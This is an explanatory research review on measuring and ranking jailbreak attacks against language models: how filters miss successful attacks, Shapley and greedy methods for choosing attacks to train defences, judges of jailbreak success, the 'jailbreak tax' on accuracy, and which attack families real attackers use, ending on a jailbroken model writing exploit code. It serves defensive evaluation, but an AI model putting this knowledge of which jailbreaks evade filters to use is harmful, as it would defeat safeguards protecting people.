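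The main statistic, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. A useless score gives 0.5. This one gave 0.220 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343), so the successful attacks usually looked less harmful than the failed ones. The score was still fairly good at telling harmful jailbroken prompts from harmless ones (AUROC 0.803).

This matters for a filter that can block only a limited share of harmless prompts. At a threshold that blocked 5.7% of harmless prompts, the filter stopped 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed without it, but only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. It reduced harm, but most of the attacks it stopped were ones the model would have refused anyway.

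Here d is lower for the attacks that succeed, so attacks that work without the filter also tend to get past it. Prompt Guard showed the opposite pattern, catching several of the most successful attacks almost every time. Both results make sense, because the first filter checks for harmful intent, which a good jailbreak hides, while Prompt Guard seems to recognise familiar jailbreaks, including some very effective ones. However, Luo and colleagues ranked individual prompts, whereas Chu and colleagues ranked whole attack methods.

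The result is less certain on other models. With each model's own score, the AUROC was 0.078 on Qwen, based on only 10 successful attacks, and 0.470 on Mistral, which is no better than chance. The team also tested seven published attack methods on Llama, using two judges. Six of these 14 comparisons were clearly below chance and none were clearly above it. But all the comparisons across models and attacks use the same 200 requests, and Luo and colleagues estimate that together they are equivalent to only about 2.5 independent comparisons.

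The labels are also uncertain. The main judge counted 27 successes on Llama and the second counted 14, all among those 27, but both sets of labels gave the same AUROC, 0.220. A third judge marked about 30% of word-for-word refusals as successes, so the researchers left it out of their conclusions. Agreement among all three was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No human checked the labels. Three of the five jailbreak families had only two successes each.

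The model's internal activity contains information about which attacks will work. When Luo and colleagues trained a new score on actual outcomes, its AUROC on the jailbroken harmful prompts was 0.930. With the same number of prompts let through, the share that produced harmful answers fell from 35% to 6%. The new score's AUROC fell to 0.875 on jailbreak families left out of its training and to 0.725 on a separate collection of jailbreaks.

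## Can attacks be valued one at a time?

Zhou and colleagues compare success rates with a ranking of attacks by value, which comes from defences each built from a single attack. A defender with ten attacks would more likely use several. The best few to use together may not be the ones that score highest alone, because some attacks overlap and others complement each other.

### Redundancy and complementarity

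Take three imaginary attacks, A, B and C, and an undefended model that scores zero. Defences built from each selection score as follows:

| Attacks used | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, v | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

A and B are redundant. Each does well alone, but adding B to A raises the score by only 0.05, perhaps because both expose the same weakness. A and C are complementary: they score 0.80 together, although their separate scores add up to only 0.70. For any two attacks a and b, the interaction is

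v({a, b}) − v({a}) − v({b}) + v(∅),

where v(∅) is the undefended score. It is −0.43 for A and B and +0.10 for A and C. If there were no interactions at all, among pairs or larger groups, a defender could value attacks one at a time and add up the results.

Real attacks can be very redundant. Obidov and colleagues, whose defence adjusts a model's attention heads, also trained a version on a mix of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and optimised suffixes. It refused 96.6% of attack prompts on average, slightly less than the version trained on human-written jailbreaks alone. This is partly a ceiling effect. The undefended models already refused most attack prompts, so once one kind of example has closed most of the remaining gap, the others can add little.

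Attacks seem to be most redundant when they look alike. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) studied attacks that plant misleading text in a model's input, which are not jailbreaks but raise the same question. Training on one family of planted sentences protected against other such families almost as well as against the family used in training. Training on character noise lowered the success rate of character-noise attacks by only 5.8 percentage points, and that of a related family using unusual Unicode characters by 3.7.

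*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text through a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". The researchers listed the experts most important to safety for each of three types of attack on the model OLMoE. Any two lists shared 31% to 38% of the experts that appeared on either, about five times the overlap expected by chance. Training on one type of attack repaired the shared experts but left weaknesses in those specific to the other attacks. Training on a mixture of attack types gave nearly perfect protection.

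*TRIDENT* (2025) also found a benefit from training on varied attacks. It trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful instructions, disguised as questions about the past for one version, by an automatic rewriting attack for another, and with a range of tactics for the third. The third was the safest. This shows that the tactics don't overlap completely, but not that they are strictly complementary, which would require the combined gain to exceed the sum of the separate gains.

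### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a group, takes these interactions into account by averaging over them. Add the attacks one by one, in every possible order, and record how much each raises the score when it joins:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| A, C, B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
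| B, A, C | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| B, C, A | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| C, A, B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| C, B, A | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.328** | **0.268** | **0.253** |

Many of these orders put the same attacks ahead of attack i, so the usual formula groups them. For n attacks, the Shapley value of attack i is

φᵢ = the sum, over every set S that leaves out i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

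The factor in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the attacks in S come before i. The values always add up to the score with all the attacks minus the score with none, which is 0.85 here. Zhou and colleagues call the result AttackSHAP when the items are attacks and v is defensive value.

A defender with room for two attacks would pick A and B whether ranking by Shapley value or single-attack value. That pair scores 0.55, the lowest of the three possible pairs, while A and C would score 0.80. Shapley values partly reflect what C adds to the other attacks, but they also include the 0.48 that B would add if A weren't there.

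An attack's Shapley value also depends on which other attacks are on the list. Without B, the value of A would be (0.50 + 0.60)/2 = 0.55, so adding B, a near-copy of A, cuts A's value by 40%, even though A protects as well as before. This is reasonable for splitting a reward among the attacks' inventors, but awkward for ranking jailbreaks, because an attack's score would fall whenever somebody published a variant of it.

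Zhou and colleagues compare the Shapley value with two scores that take less computation. One is the gain from using an attack alone, v({a}) − v(∅), which gives the same ranking as single-attack value. The other is the leave-one-out value, the loss from removing an attack from the full list. Each takes n + 1 evaluations of v. In the example, the leave-one-out values are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.30, so ranking by them correctly selects A and C. But leave-one-out has the opposite weakness, because if two excellent attacks are exact copies, removing either one loses no value and both score zero.

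### When a Shapley ranking picks a good set

Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem with individual training examples in place of attacks, using a method called Data Shapley. In some experiments, picking the examples with the highest values worked much better than picking at random, but in others it had no advantage.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, explain why both can happen. They prove that, without assumptions about v, no rule for choosing the better of two sets from Shapley values alone can guarantee better results than guessing. Ten attacks have 1,023 non-empty selections, each with its own score. The Shapley calculation reduces these scores to ten numbers, so very different tables of scores can give the same values.

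Their example has three items. In the first case, each item covers a different third of the test, so any two together score 2/3. In the second, items 1 and 2 cover the same two-thirds, and item 3 covers the rest. Every item has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, but in the second case items 1 and 2 together score 2/3, while items 1 and 3 together score 1.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a Shapley ranking picks the best set of every size if v has the form

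v(S) = f(w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over the items in S),

where each item has a fixed weight wᵢ and f is an increasing function. Under this condition, diminishing returns do no harm as long as they depend only on the total weight so far. The trouble comes from overlap between particular items. The example with A, B and C can't have this form, because B scores more than C alone, which requires B to have the larger weight, while A and C score more than A and B, which requires the reverse.

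A Shapley ranking is also good at separating useful items from useless ones. In experiments with simple classifiers, Wang and colleagues found that selecting examples by Shapley value was hardly better than random selection on clean data, and sometimes worse. When they deliberately mislabelled many examples, the Shapley selection came close to or beat the best of 50,000 random selections. This suggests that Shapley values could help a defender discard a few worthless attack categories but are less reliable for choosing among good ones.

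How bad the choice can get depends on how much the items overlap. In *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure overlap with the curvature c. Each item's ratio is what it adds when it joins last divided by what it scores alone, and c is 1 minus the smallest ratio. If adding an item never lowers the score and returns always diminish, the top k items by Shapley value score at least (1 − c)² times as much as the best set of k. This guarantees only 25% of the best score when c = 0.5, and only 1% when c = 0.9. Chi, Wu and colleagues describe the bound as more useful for explaining failures than for predicting success.

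They also computed the best possible order for adding examples in small selections from eight datasets. The best existing method for each dataset fell short of this order by 8% to 24%, averaged over selection sizes. On one dataset, the best existing method was random order.

One remedy is to keep more than one number per item. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, calculate a separate Shapley value for each training example's effect on each test item. They then add up a selected set's values for every test item, and choose the set that maximises

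the sum, over the test items, of −exp(−λ × the set's total value for that item),

where λ is a setting to tune. The exponential flattens out, so a set gains little from being even stronger on items it already handles and more from covering its gaps. This method beat an ordinary Shapley ranking at every selection size in their main experiments, which included fine-tuning Llama-2-7B.

For jailbreaks, this would mean recording how much each attack helps against each category in the test, which could also explain why role-play does so well. However, the theory behind the method assumes that a training example that helps on a given test item never hurts on that item, whatever other examples it is combined with. The results on Ministral-3-8B suggest that attacks may not be so consistent.

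### Building the set directly

Zhou and colleagues propose two ways to choose a set without scoring the attacks separately. The simpler is greedy selection. Build a defence from each attack alone and keep the attack that scores best. Then try adding each of the remaining attacks to it, keep the best addition, and repeat until there are k attacks. The first round takes n defence runs, the next n − 1, and so on, for a total of

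nk − k(k − 1)/2.

With A, B and C, greedy selection keeps A and then picks C, which adds 0.30, over B, which adds only 0.05. It reaches the best pair in five runs. With ten attacks, greedy selection takes 19 runs to choose two and 34 to choose four, while trying every selection would take 45 and 210.

There is a well-known guarantee for greedy selection. If adding an item never lowers the score and returns always diminish, the greedy set scores at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best set does. Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, extend this to items that complement each other. Their guarantee is

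(1/α) × (1 − e^(−αγ)).

Here γ is 1 if returns always diminish and lower if items can be worth more together than separately, while α measures how much an item's contribution can shrink when other items are included. In the three-attack example, γ is about 0.78 and α is 0.9, so greedy selection is guaranteed at least 56% of the best score. In this case it finds the best pair.

Greedy selection can fail when attacks strongly complement each other. If two further attacks scored 0.10 each alone but 0.90 together, greedy selection would still start with A and never try that pair.

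In the second method, Zhou and colleagues write each selection of attacks as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each attack. They train a model, called a surrogate, to predict the selection's score, v, from the string. They can then search all the predicted scores, or calculate Shapley values from them, without building more defences.

They tested the surrogate on real scores from Qwen2.5-7B under adversarial training. After training on 150 measured selections, its predictions explained 83% of the variation in the scores of another 150 (R² = 0.828), with an average error of 0.066. Training on only 50 selections gave an R² of 0.779, and training on 200 gave no improvement over 150.

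These are good predictions, but they don't show that attacks interact, because Zhou and colleagues don't report how well a plain sum of one weight per attack would have done. If it had also explained about 80% of the variation, valuing attacks one at a time would be nearly good enough in this setting. Fitting that sum to the existing 300 scores could settle this without more fine-tuning. The same scores could be used for the check that Wang and colleagues recommend, which is to fit the form f(w₀ + sum of weights) and see how much variation it leaves unexplained.

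The surrogate also saves only a modest number of runs for a list this short. With the roughly 200 runs reported to be enough to train it, a defender could measure almost every set of four directly. The surrogate makes more sense for longer lists, or for a defender who wants Shapley values as well as good sets of several sizes.

### Ninety artificial lists of attacks

For a larger test, Zhou and colleagues generated 90 artificial tables, each scoring all 1,048,576 possible selections from 20 imaginary attacks, so they knew the best set of each size. A third of the tables start from a strength for each attack, a third from the areas each attack covers, and a third from a base value plus variation between selections. All include diminishing gains, a small bonus for variety, and pairs of attacks that are redundant or complementary.

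The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement over random selection each method achieved:

(method's score − average random score) / (best score − average random score).

| Method | 1 attack | 3 attacks | 5 attacks | 7 attacks | 9 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attack value | 100% | 53% | 47% | 38% | 32% |
| Leave-one-out value | 34% | 36% | 45% | 57% | 64% |
| Exact Shapley value | 65% | 61% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
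| Greedy selection | 100% | 85% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Search with the surrogate | 60% | 73% | 74% | 80% | 85% |

Single-attack value by definition identifies the best attack when only one is chosen, but it gets steadily worse as the set grows. Leave-one-out improves as the set grows, because it measures what an attack adds to a nearly complete list. The Shapley value averages an attack's contribution over sets of all sizes and works fairly well at every size, but greedy selection always does better.

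The differences look smaller in raw scores. For nine attacks, random selection averaged 0.67, the Shapley ranking 0.82, greedy selection 0.84 and the best sets 0.89. Greedy selection takes less computation than exact Shapley values, since it needs 144 evaluations for nine attacks instead of the whole table. If it took much more, a defender might reasonably decide that its small advantage over the Shapley ranking wasn't worth the effort.

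The researchers built redundancy and complementarity into these tables, so rankings that ignore these interactions were bound to perform worse. How much worse depends on how strong the researchers made the interactions. The experiment fairly compares selection methods, but it provides no evidence about how real jailbreaks interact.

### Choosing attacks for Ministral-3-8B

The only published comparison of these selection methods on a real model uses Ministral-3-8B with in-context defence and the score that combines robustness with over-refusal. Zhou and colleagues number the ten attacks from 0 to 9:

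| How the attacks were chosen | Two attacks | Score | Four attacks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | 0.196 | None | 0.196 |
| At random (average of five sets) | Various | 0.618 | Various | 0.534 |
| Highest success rate | 1, 8 | 0.572 | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 0.861 |
| Highest single-attack value | 2, 4 | 0.538 | 0, 2, 4, 5 | 0.545 |
| Highest leave-one-out value | 2, 8 | 0.645 | 2, 7, 8, 9 | 0.562 |
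| Greedy selection | 1, 2 | 0.854 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 0.940 |

Search with the surrogate chose the same sets as greedy selection. The comparison did not include a Shapley ranking, so using one to choose attacks for a real model remains untested.

The table provides the best evidence that real jailbreaks can't be valued one at a time. Attack 4 is among the top two by single-attack value, and attack 1 isn't in the top four. But adding attack 1 to attack 2 gives 0.854, while adding attack 4 gives 0.538. Fixed weights for each attack couldn't produce both the ranking and these scores, even with the increasing function that Wang and colleagues allow, unless noise put attack 4 ahead of attack 1 in the single-attack tests. Greedy selection must have started with attack 2, the best single attack, but the other three attacks in its final set rank below fourth on their own.

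The paper presents these results as showing that neither choosing attacks by success rate nor choosing them by single-attack value reliably finds the best set. That is true, but choosing by success rate did better at both set sizes. For two attacks, the difference was small and both methods scored below the random average. For four, the set chosen by success rate scored 0.861, about 80% of the way from the random average to the greedy set, while the set chosen by single-attack value barely beat random selection.

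On Llama-3-8B, success rate was judged against single-attack value and correlated only weakly with it. On Ministral, however, a defender choosing four attacks would have done much better using success rate than single-attack value. A low correlation with single-attack value is therefore not, by itself, a strong argument against success rate for someone who plans to use several attacks.

Success rate may do well because an attack that often succeeds on Ministral points to failures that count in the robustness score, but the result could also be luck. The success-rate set shares three of its four attacks with the greedy set, and about 12% of random sets of four would share at least three. Success rate also did poorly with two attacks, and the comparison covers only one model and has no error bars.

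### More attacks can make a defence worse

Adding attacks 7 and 9 to attacks 2 and 8 lowered the score from 0.645 to 0.562. The random sets of four also scored lower on average than the random pairs, though an average of five sets is weak evidence. Over-refusal alone probably doesn't explain the drop of 0.083. It has a weight of only 0.2, so if robustness had stayed the same, the defence's refusal rate on harmless requests would have had to rise by about 42 percentage points.

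These results also violate the assumption behind the greedy guarantee, which Bian and colleagues prove only for scores that never fall when an item is added. Greedy selection may still work well, as it seems to have done here, but it no longer has a guaranteed minimum performance. A defender should also compare the scores after each round, since the best set might be smaller than the budget allows.

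One possible cause is the order of the examples in the prompt. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) tested a single safe example against attacks that fill a prompt with examples of harmful compliance. On Llama-3.1-8B, the safe example worked best immediately before the model's answer. An in-context defence may be similarly sensitive to order, in which case v(S) depends on the order of the examples as well as on which attacks are in S. Four blocks of examples can go in 24 orders, and adding an attack may push a useful example into a worse position.

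### How much to trust the greedy scores

Greedy selection has an advantage in the Ministral comparison because it is judged by the same score that it maximises. At each step it picks the highest measured score, which random error has probably pushed up. If ten defences were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the one with the highest score would look about 0.03 better than it was. That is too small to explain the lead of 0.28 over the success-rate pair, but it could account for a fair part of the 0.08 lead for four attacks.

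The test prompts were separate from the examples used to build the defences, but that doesn't solve this problem. A defender would need a third group of prompts, used only to score the chosen set. If the defender is worried about new kinds of jailbreak, that group should contain attack families that weren't used in the selection.

The combined score penalises over-refusal so mildly that 0.940 could mean a 92.5% reduction in attack success with no over-refusal, or a 100% reduction with 30% of the harmless requests refused.

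Greedy selection also used far more information than the success-rate ranking, which needs no defence runs. Its 34 runs for four attacks are practical when each run means changing a prompt and testing the model, but much less so when each means fine-tuning. With the prompt defence, it is also practical to test every pair of attacks. Greedy selection tried only the nine pairs that include attack 2, and measuring the other 36 would show whether 0.854 is the best score for a pair.

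## Do attacks that succeed more often do more harm?

Besides its defensive value, an attack matters because of the harm people do with it. An attack that is judged successful leads to harm only if real attackers use the method, the model's answer is correct and usable, and somebody acts on it.

For attacks on one kind of request, a simple model of this is

expected harm = attempts × success rate × usable share × chance of action × severity.

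The usable share is the fraction of judged successes that would really help the attacker, and the chance of action is how often a usable answer leads to the harm. If all the other factors were similar for every attack, ranking attacks by success rate would also rank them by harm. In this made-up example they aren't:

| | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by real attackers | 100 | 1,000 |
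| Success rate | 60% | 15% |
| Usable share | 10% | 80% |
| Usable answers | 6 | 120 |

X succeeds four times as often as Y, but Y gives attackers 20 times as many usable answers.

### Empty and invented answers

An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 harmful requests and scores each answer as

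score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is, and the benchmark rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1. An answer that doesn't refuse but contains nothing specific or convincing scores zero, the same as a refusal.

The researchers also paid people to rate answers produced with 17 jailbreaks. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, ranking the jailbreaks by StrongREJECT score gave nearly the same order as the human ratings (rho 0.85). Ranking them by how often the answers contained none of the usual refusal phrases gave a rho of −0.39. That is far below 0.85, though with only 17 jailbreaks it isn't clearly different from zero.

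Souly and colleagues then tested whether jailbreaks make models less capable. They tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safeguards, so that refusals couldn't explain bad answers. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the same jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that most often avoided refusals from safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers.

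If this held generally, the most successful attacks would tend to be the least useful. However, keyword matching determined whether a response counted as a refusal. An attack that confuses models would do well on this measure and also make their answers worse, so the measure may have created part of the trade-off.

An answer can also be specific, convincing and false. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, introduced a benchmark called BabyBLUE to catch such cases. It checks answers in three stages:

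1. Does the answer comply with the harmful request?
2. Is the text coherent and relevant to the context?
3. Does the content work? Depending on the request, this means running code in an isolated environment, comparing technical claims with reference knowledge from experts, or checking that abusive text is really abusive.

Human experts reviewed 200 answers and counted 90 as real successes. HarmBench's trained classifier identified 70 of these but also counted 40 of the 110 failures as successes. BabyBLUE identified 68 and counted only 11 of the failures as successes.

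Stricter checking lowers success rates a lot, but it may not change how attacks rank by much. Mei and colleagues published success rates on Mistral-7B for seven attacks and for direct requests. Their rates give a Spearman's rho of 0.84 between the HarmBench ranking and the stricter BabyBLUE ranking. On Llama 2 7B, rho is 0.96. The rankings agree partly because BabyBLUE uses the HarmBench classifier in its first stage.

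Keyword matching is a much poorer guide, with a rho of 0.39 against BabyBLUE on Mistral. Tree search by a second model succeeded 80% of the time when scored by keywords, 26% when scored by HarmBench and 14% when scored by BabyBLUE. Asking directly succeeded 15% of the time when scored by BabyBLUE, so by that measure the tree search gave an attacker no advantage.

Better judges haven't solved the problem. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a widely used GPT-4-based method overestimates success rates by 27% on average. The paper sorts answers into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and real successes. In its tests, a rewriting attack produced mainly unhelpful answers. The same kind of attack ranked first at every call budget in the comparison by He and colleagues, so the most successful method by the usual count could rank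 much lower by usable answers.

Liu and colleagues judge correctness by comparing each answer with a reference that GPT-3.5 Turbo helped to write. This is a reasonable way to catch off-topic answers, but a weak test of whether dangerous technical advice is accurate.

### The jailbreak tax

Researchers can rarely check the answers to dangerous questions, because checking takes expertise and testing something like bomb instructions is unsafe. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They could then jailbreak the models and check whether the answers were correct.

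The researchers produced the refusals in three ways. For some tests, they used a system prompt to instruct Llama 3.1 models not to answer questions on biology or mathematics. For others, they trained the models further on questions paired with refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's own safety training would make it refuse.

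The rewording itself might have made the problems harder. To control for this, the researchers reworded them again, replacing the bombs with unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model still solved in this version.

If B is the original model's accuracy and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers, then

jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B.

A tax of 0 means that the jailbreak recovers the model's full ability. The team tested eight attacks on five benchmarks, including biosecurity questions, school mathematics and competition mathematics. One of the eight was a genetic search. The paper describes the losses from the other seven on Llama 3.1 70B, with the refusal prompt, roughly as follows:

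| Attack | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Overriding the system prompt | None on biosecurity or school mathematics |
| Further training to undo the refusals | Little |
| Many examples of compliance in the prompt | Little |
| Optimised suffix | Much less than tree search on school mathematics |
| Translation | Over 40% on the hardest competition problems |
| Tree search by a second model | Over 40% on the hardest competition problems |
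| Iterative refinement by a second model | 91% on school mathematics, over 80% on the hardest competition problems |

The original model solved 93.9% of the school problems, so a 91% loss leaves an accuracy of about 8%. The losses were smaller on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the largest for any attack was 26%. Iterative refinement and tree search both got answers from it more than 99% of the time.

Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. Optimised suffixes and tree search had similar success rates on school mathematics but reduced accuracy by very different amounts. On the largest Llama model, the most successful attacks on biosecurity questions tended to reduce accuracy slightly more. Eight attacks are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

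Even if the tax is unrelated to success rate, it can reverse a ranking of attacks by success rate. Suppose one attack always gets an answer but loses 91% of the model's accuracy, and another gets an answer to only 20% of questions but loses no accuracy. Out of every 100 questions that the original model would have answered correctly, the first attack gets about 9 correct answers and the second about 20.

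Two features of the experiment complicate the comparison. First, the tax covers only the questions that the model answered. The attack with many examples of compliance succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biosecurity questions, and if those were the easier ones, its low tax makes the attack look better than it is. Second, in iterative refinement and tree search, a helper model rewrites the prompt and may change the question, although the researchers told it not to in tree search and in one version of iterative refinement. If a changed question leads to a wrong answer, the attacker is still left with a wrong answer, but this doesn't show that the jailbroken model has become less capable.

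Iterative refinement was also one of the two most effective attacks in the StrongREJECT tests. Both results can be right, because StrongREJECT does not score whether an answer is correct, and its requests are deliberately simple enough for a moderately capable model. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem can still look specific and convincing. How much harm an attack enables may therefore depend on whether the task needs plausible text, such as disinformation, or correct reasoning.

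### Smaller losses in newer models

Nikolić and colleagues found similar losses in Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which suggested that better models wouldn't reduce the tax. Newer results from Anthropic point the other way. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to a range of Claude models and tested them on five sets of harmless science questions, mostly from biology. These are the accuracies of the weakest and strongest configurations, before and after jailbreaking, with the loss in brackets:

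| Questions | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% to 39.1% (39%) | 92.4% to 87.3% (6%) |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2% to 55.1% (33%) | 89.9% to 87.8% (2%) |
| Virology | 47.9% to 32.7% (32%) | 71.9% to 67.4% (6%) |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% to 37.5% (30%) | 66.7% to 66.7% (0%) |
| DNA cloning | 57.6% to 39.7% (31%) | 97.0% to 73.2% (25%) |

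The average loss fell from 33.1% to 7.7%, and most of the remaining loss came from the cloning questions. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking did better on every set than Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Claude model, did without a jailbreak. An attacker who can jailbreak a new model therefore gains from its extra ability despite the loss. *HarmProfile*, a benchmark built from models' safety failures, also found that the failures became more harmful and more varied as models improved.

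The two studies of the tax used different kinds of attack, which may explain much of their disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 attacks in the Anthropic study encode the request, and stronger models are better at decoding it. None of the 28 needs another language model to write the prompt, so the study leaves out iterative refinement and tree search, which caused some of the heaviest losses on Llama. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

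Jailbreaks still reduce a model's performance on some kinds of work. In a preliminary test, researchers applied nine jailbreaks to a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals, which worked as an agent on open-ended biology tasks, using tools over many steps. Its score fell by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% on single questions. The researchers had adapted the attacks to this setting only roughly, so a skilled attacker might lose less performance.

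Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe shouldn't count on jailbreaks making it less capable. An attack that they describe as the strongest known against deployed safeguards was also one of those that reduced accuracy least. Their conclusion seems right for Claude, though they studied only one family of models, and most of their 28 attacks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. If the loss of accuracy shrinks, ranking attacks by success rate would come closer to ranking them by how often they produce usable answers, at least on single questions.

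### From an answer to an act

A correct answer does no harm until somebody uses it. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose to include this step by defining

expected harm = severity × Pr(execution | model response).

The second factor is the probability that a user who has the model's response carries out the harm. The paper assumes that this probability falls as acting becomes more difficult, where difficulty covers expertise, equipment, time and legality. A language model rated severity and difficulty on five-point scales, and people checked a sample of the difficulty ratings.

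On this view, models should be most resistant to requests that are severe and cheap to carry out. Chen and colleagues found that models were instead less resistant to requests that cost less to carry out, a pattern they call inverse risk calibration. For one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the success rate for requests of medium severity fell from 34.4% at the lowest cost to 0% at the highest. Among the least severe requests, cost made no consistent difference.

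They also compared four benchmarks with the harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations. The average cost of the real requests was 1.35 in one collection and 1.13 in the other, and the benchmark averages were about 1.5 times as high. Success rates on standard benchmarks therefore give difficult projects more weight than they have in real use.

This comparison may undercount elaborate attempts in the real collections. Chen and colleagues used automatic moderation tools to find the harmful requests in the conversations, and those tools are likely to catch blunt requests but miss well-disguised ones.

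A bigger difficulty is that the formula doesn't ask what the response changed. One of the paper's own examples of a severe, cheap act is a random stabbing, for which nobody needs a chatbot. The harm that a response causes depends on a difference:

severity × [Pr(execution | response) − Pr(execution | no response)].

Many acts that take few resources may be about as likely to be carried out without a model's help as with it. A project that takes many resources is unlikely to be carried out, but expert help could make it many times more likely. Models' stronger resistance to requests for help with such projects may therefore be more sensible than the term "inverse risk calibration" implies.

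Multiplying by a five-point severity score also gives the worst outcome only five times the weight of the mildest. Suppose a mild harm, scored 1, has a 50% chance of execution and a catastrophic one, scored 5, has a 1% chance. Their expected harms are 0.5 and 0.05. If each step in severity meant ten times as much damage, they would be 0.5 and 100, and the catastrophic harm would rank higher.

The proposal also ranks requests rather than attacks. Ranking attacks this way would require each attack's success rate on each request, so that an attack gets more credit for succeeding on dangerous ones. Two attacks that both succeed 30% of the time could then score very differently.

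### Which attacks people use

A well-known argument in security research on other kinds of machine learning is that attackers seldom need sophisticated methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied systems that detect spam and phishing. They found no evidence that real attackers calculated gradients, which show the small changes to an input that would most change a model's output and normally require access to the model's internals. Phishing pages often got past a commercial detector with simple, decades-old tricks.

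Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. The winning team needed only 320 queries to the detectors but was the last of the top four to submit its solutions. The researchers therefore warn against measuring the effort behind an attack by queries alone, because an attack that needs few queries can still take a lot of expertise and time.

This argument only partly applies to language models. Finding new optimised suffixes usually takes gradients, which would make them less important than their success rates suggest. But one person can calculate a suffix on an open model and publish it, and others can then paste it into a chatbot without knowing how it works. This works less well with older suffixes. Souly and colleagues found that suffixes that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo did little against GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B.

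Evidence suggests that people mostly share simple jailbreak templates. Zhu and colleagues write that role-play templates dominate collections of circulating prompts, citing a 2023 study by Xinyue Shen and others. But role-play never succeeded on Llama-3-8B, so a popular type of jailbreak can have a low success rate.

People who attack well-defended models seem to prefer encoding a request to using an automatically optimised string. Fifteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the Anthropic study came from its bug bounty programme, in which outsiders report ways past the safeguards. Eleven of those encode the request, and by the paper's classification none uses an automatically optimised string. But the researchers selected these 15 for variety, and bug bounty participants aren't criminals, so the counts don't show how common each method is among people who intend harm.

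None of these sources reports how often malicious users try each kind of attack, which we would need to know to rank attacks by harm. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats the claim that no real attacker is known to have used gradients, but it cites Apruzzese for this and adds no new observations.

Each way of collecting evidence has its own bias. Public collections over-represent prompts that are easy to copy and fun to share, and bug bounties over-represent attacks that beat the sponsor's current filters. Records of misuse contain only the attempts that somebody noticed, and attacks that get past the safeguards may be less likely to be noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that real attackers may compute gradients "but we cannot prove it (yet)". If a few capable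 attackers were using very successful methods that were hard to detect, the records would probably still show mostly crude ones.

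## How do developers and evaluators rate how serious an attack is?

There are no good records of which attacks criminals use, so a developer who hears about a new jailbreak has to judge how dangerous it is before anyone has done harm with it. Until the summer of 2026, the industry had no common scale for rating that danger. Several organisations then proposed one, after a disagreement about a single jailbreak led to a leading model being offline for almost three weeks.

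### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The same day, it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and therefore only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

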